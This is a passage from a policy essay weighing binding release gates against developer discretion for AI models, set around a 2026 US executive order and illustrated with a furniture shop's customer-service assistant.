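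The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. In its view, the restrictions on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only. The centre is a liberal think tank that opposes the administration on many subjects, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the result similarly. It adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

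The other side can point to the text of section 3(c). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", but notes that it creates substantial machinery for reviewing models before release. Companies may also take part out of self-interest, as Just Security observes industries often do with voluntary rules. An AI developer might want advance warning of the government's concerns or a good relationship with a large customer.

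Both sides are partly right. The order doesn't create a licence, since a developer can skip the review without violating it. But in June and July the government removed one company's models from public access and decided when another could launch broadly, which had much the same effect as licensing for those two companies. Two cases are too few to show how the government treats other developers.

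It is hard to say more because the rules are secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete, but the official gave no details. A records request by the group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the question of which models it covers among those still unanswered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

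The furniture shop's assistant is far too weak to come under the order, but the order might cover the model the shop rents. If the shop had built its assistant on Fable 5, the June suspension could have taken it offline overnight. A shop that depends on one supplier should test its service with a second model before launch and keep that version ready.

### The case for binding gates

The manager who decides on a launch usually has something to gain from it. By the time the report arrives, the company has announced a date, paid for advertisements and promised the directors new sales. A flaw that everyone would have called unacceptable three months earlier can start to look tolerable. If the company wrote a rule before the test about which findings should stop a release, that conclusion is harder to reach, because the manager has to break the rule openly instead of reinterpreting the finding.

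Letting findings block a release is especially valuable where a later repair doesn't undo the harm. The shop can refund an overcharged customer, but it can't make a stranger forget a customer's address or illness. If a leak would harm customers far more than a two-week delay would harm the shop, the shop should be willing to delay even when a leak is fairly unlikely. But advice alone doesn't correct for the fact that the shop bears the cost of the delay while customers bear most of the harm from a leak.

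One of the strongest arguments for letting findings block the release of the most capable models comes from Anthropic, which such a rule would restrict. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports Amodei's proposal to require tests for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that automates its own development. In the same June essay, Amodei wrote that AI is advancing very fast while political institutions react very slowly. Anthropic's support weakens the claim that no serious developer could work under such a rule, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic might gain from rules that smaller competitors would find expensive.

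A release gate also needs a reliable measurement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the 2026 order rules out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the US FDA approves medicines. It argues that the order still builds part of what such an agency would need, namely a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

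The test would deserve more trust if the agency that set the standard did not also decide who meets it. Under the order, the NSA's director does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this and proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, do the assessments while government agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time, but an independent assessor could catch errors that the NSA misses.

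### The case for developer discretion

Defenders of discretion reply that a test report can't contain everything relevant to a launch. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a two-stage process in which the developer's own teams assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. It notes that whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on the setting where people will use the model. The forum speaks for developers, but the argument has some merit. A flaw in the shop's email tool would be serious if 50,000 customers could use the assistant, but trivial if only six employees could and the tool were switched off.

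Letting findings block a release can also make testing worse. If any high-severity finding delays the launch, managers have a reason to hire lenient testers, exclude the riskiest parts from the rules of engagement, or press for a medium rating when they review the draft report. Engineers may stop mentioning weaknesses they already know about. A report that can't delay the launch doesn't create these incentives, and testers may more easily get full access and honest answers.

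A rigid release rule can even keep a worse version in use. If the shop has already launched, and an update repairs ten flaws but introduces one high-severity flaw, a rule against releasing anything with a high rating would leave customers exposed to the original ten. It makes more sense to compare the new version with the old one, which requires judgement.

A government that can block releases can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or favour one it likes, and secret criteria make such abuse hard to detect. Stratfor warns that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. OpenAI accepted the restrictions on GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. These objections are strongest against the secretive system of 2026. Published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal to a court would address much of the concern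 about abuse, but not the concern about foreign competition.

Many developers would rather regulate themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls in September 2026. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but says that important questions remain open. A "morally binding" promise can work if breaking it is visible and has serious consequences. The vague frameworks and the scarcity of public responses to findings give some reason to doubt that these conditions will be met.

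### A narrow gate for the furniture shop

The objections to gates apply mainly to rules that depend on severity ratings or on the total number of open findings. The shop could instead write down a few outcomes that would stop the launch, whatever rating the testers give them. It might choose these two:

- a customer or stranger can get another customer's personal data
- the assistant can send money or email to someone the signed-in customer has no right to choose

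Under this rule, the missing address check would block the launch, but the 40-euro sofa would not. The shop could have an employee confirm any unusual price, or accept the risk in writing. For attacks that work only sometimes, the rule would also set how many times the testers must try and how many successes are allowed.

Under this rule, a manager could still manipulate the result by choosing lenient testers or excluding the mail program from the test. The shop can reduce the risk by having someone else choose the testers and by withholding from customers any part the testers have not yet examined. The directors may need to override the rule in an emergency, for instance if the old service is leaking more data than the new one would. They would then have to sign the risk acceptance themselves and set a date for the repair.
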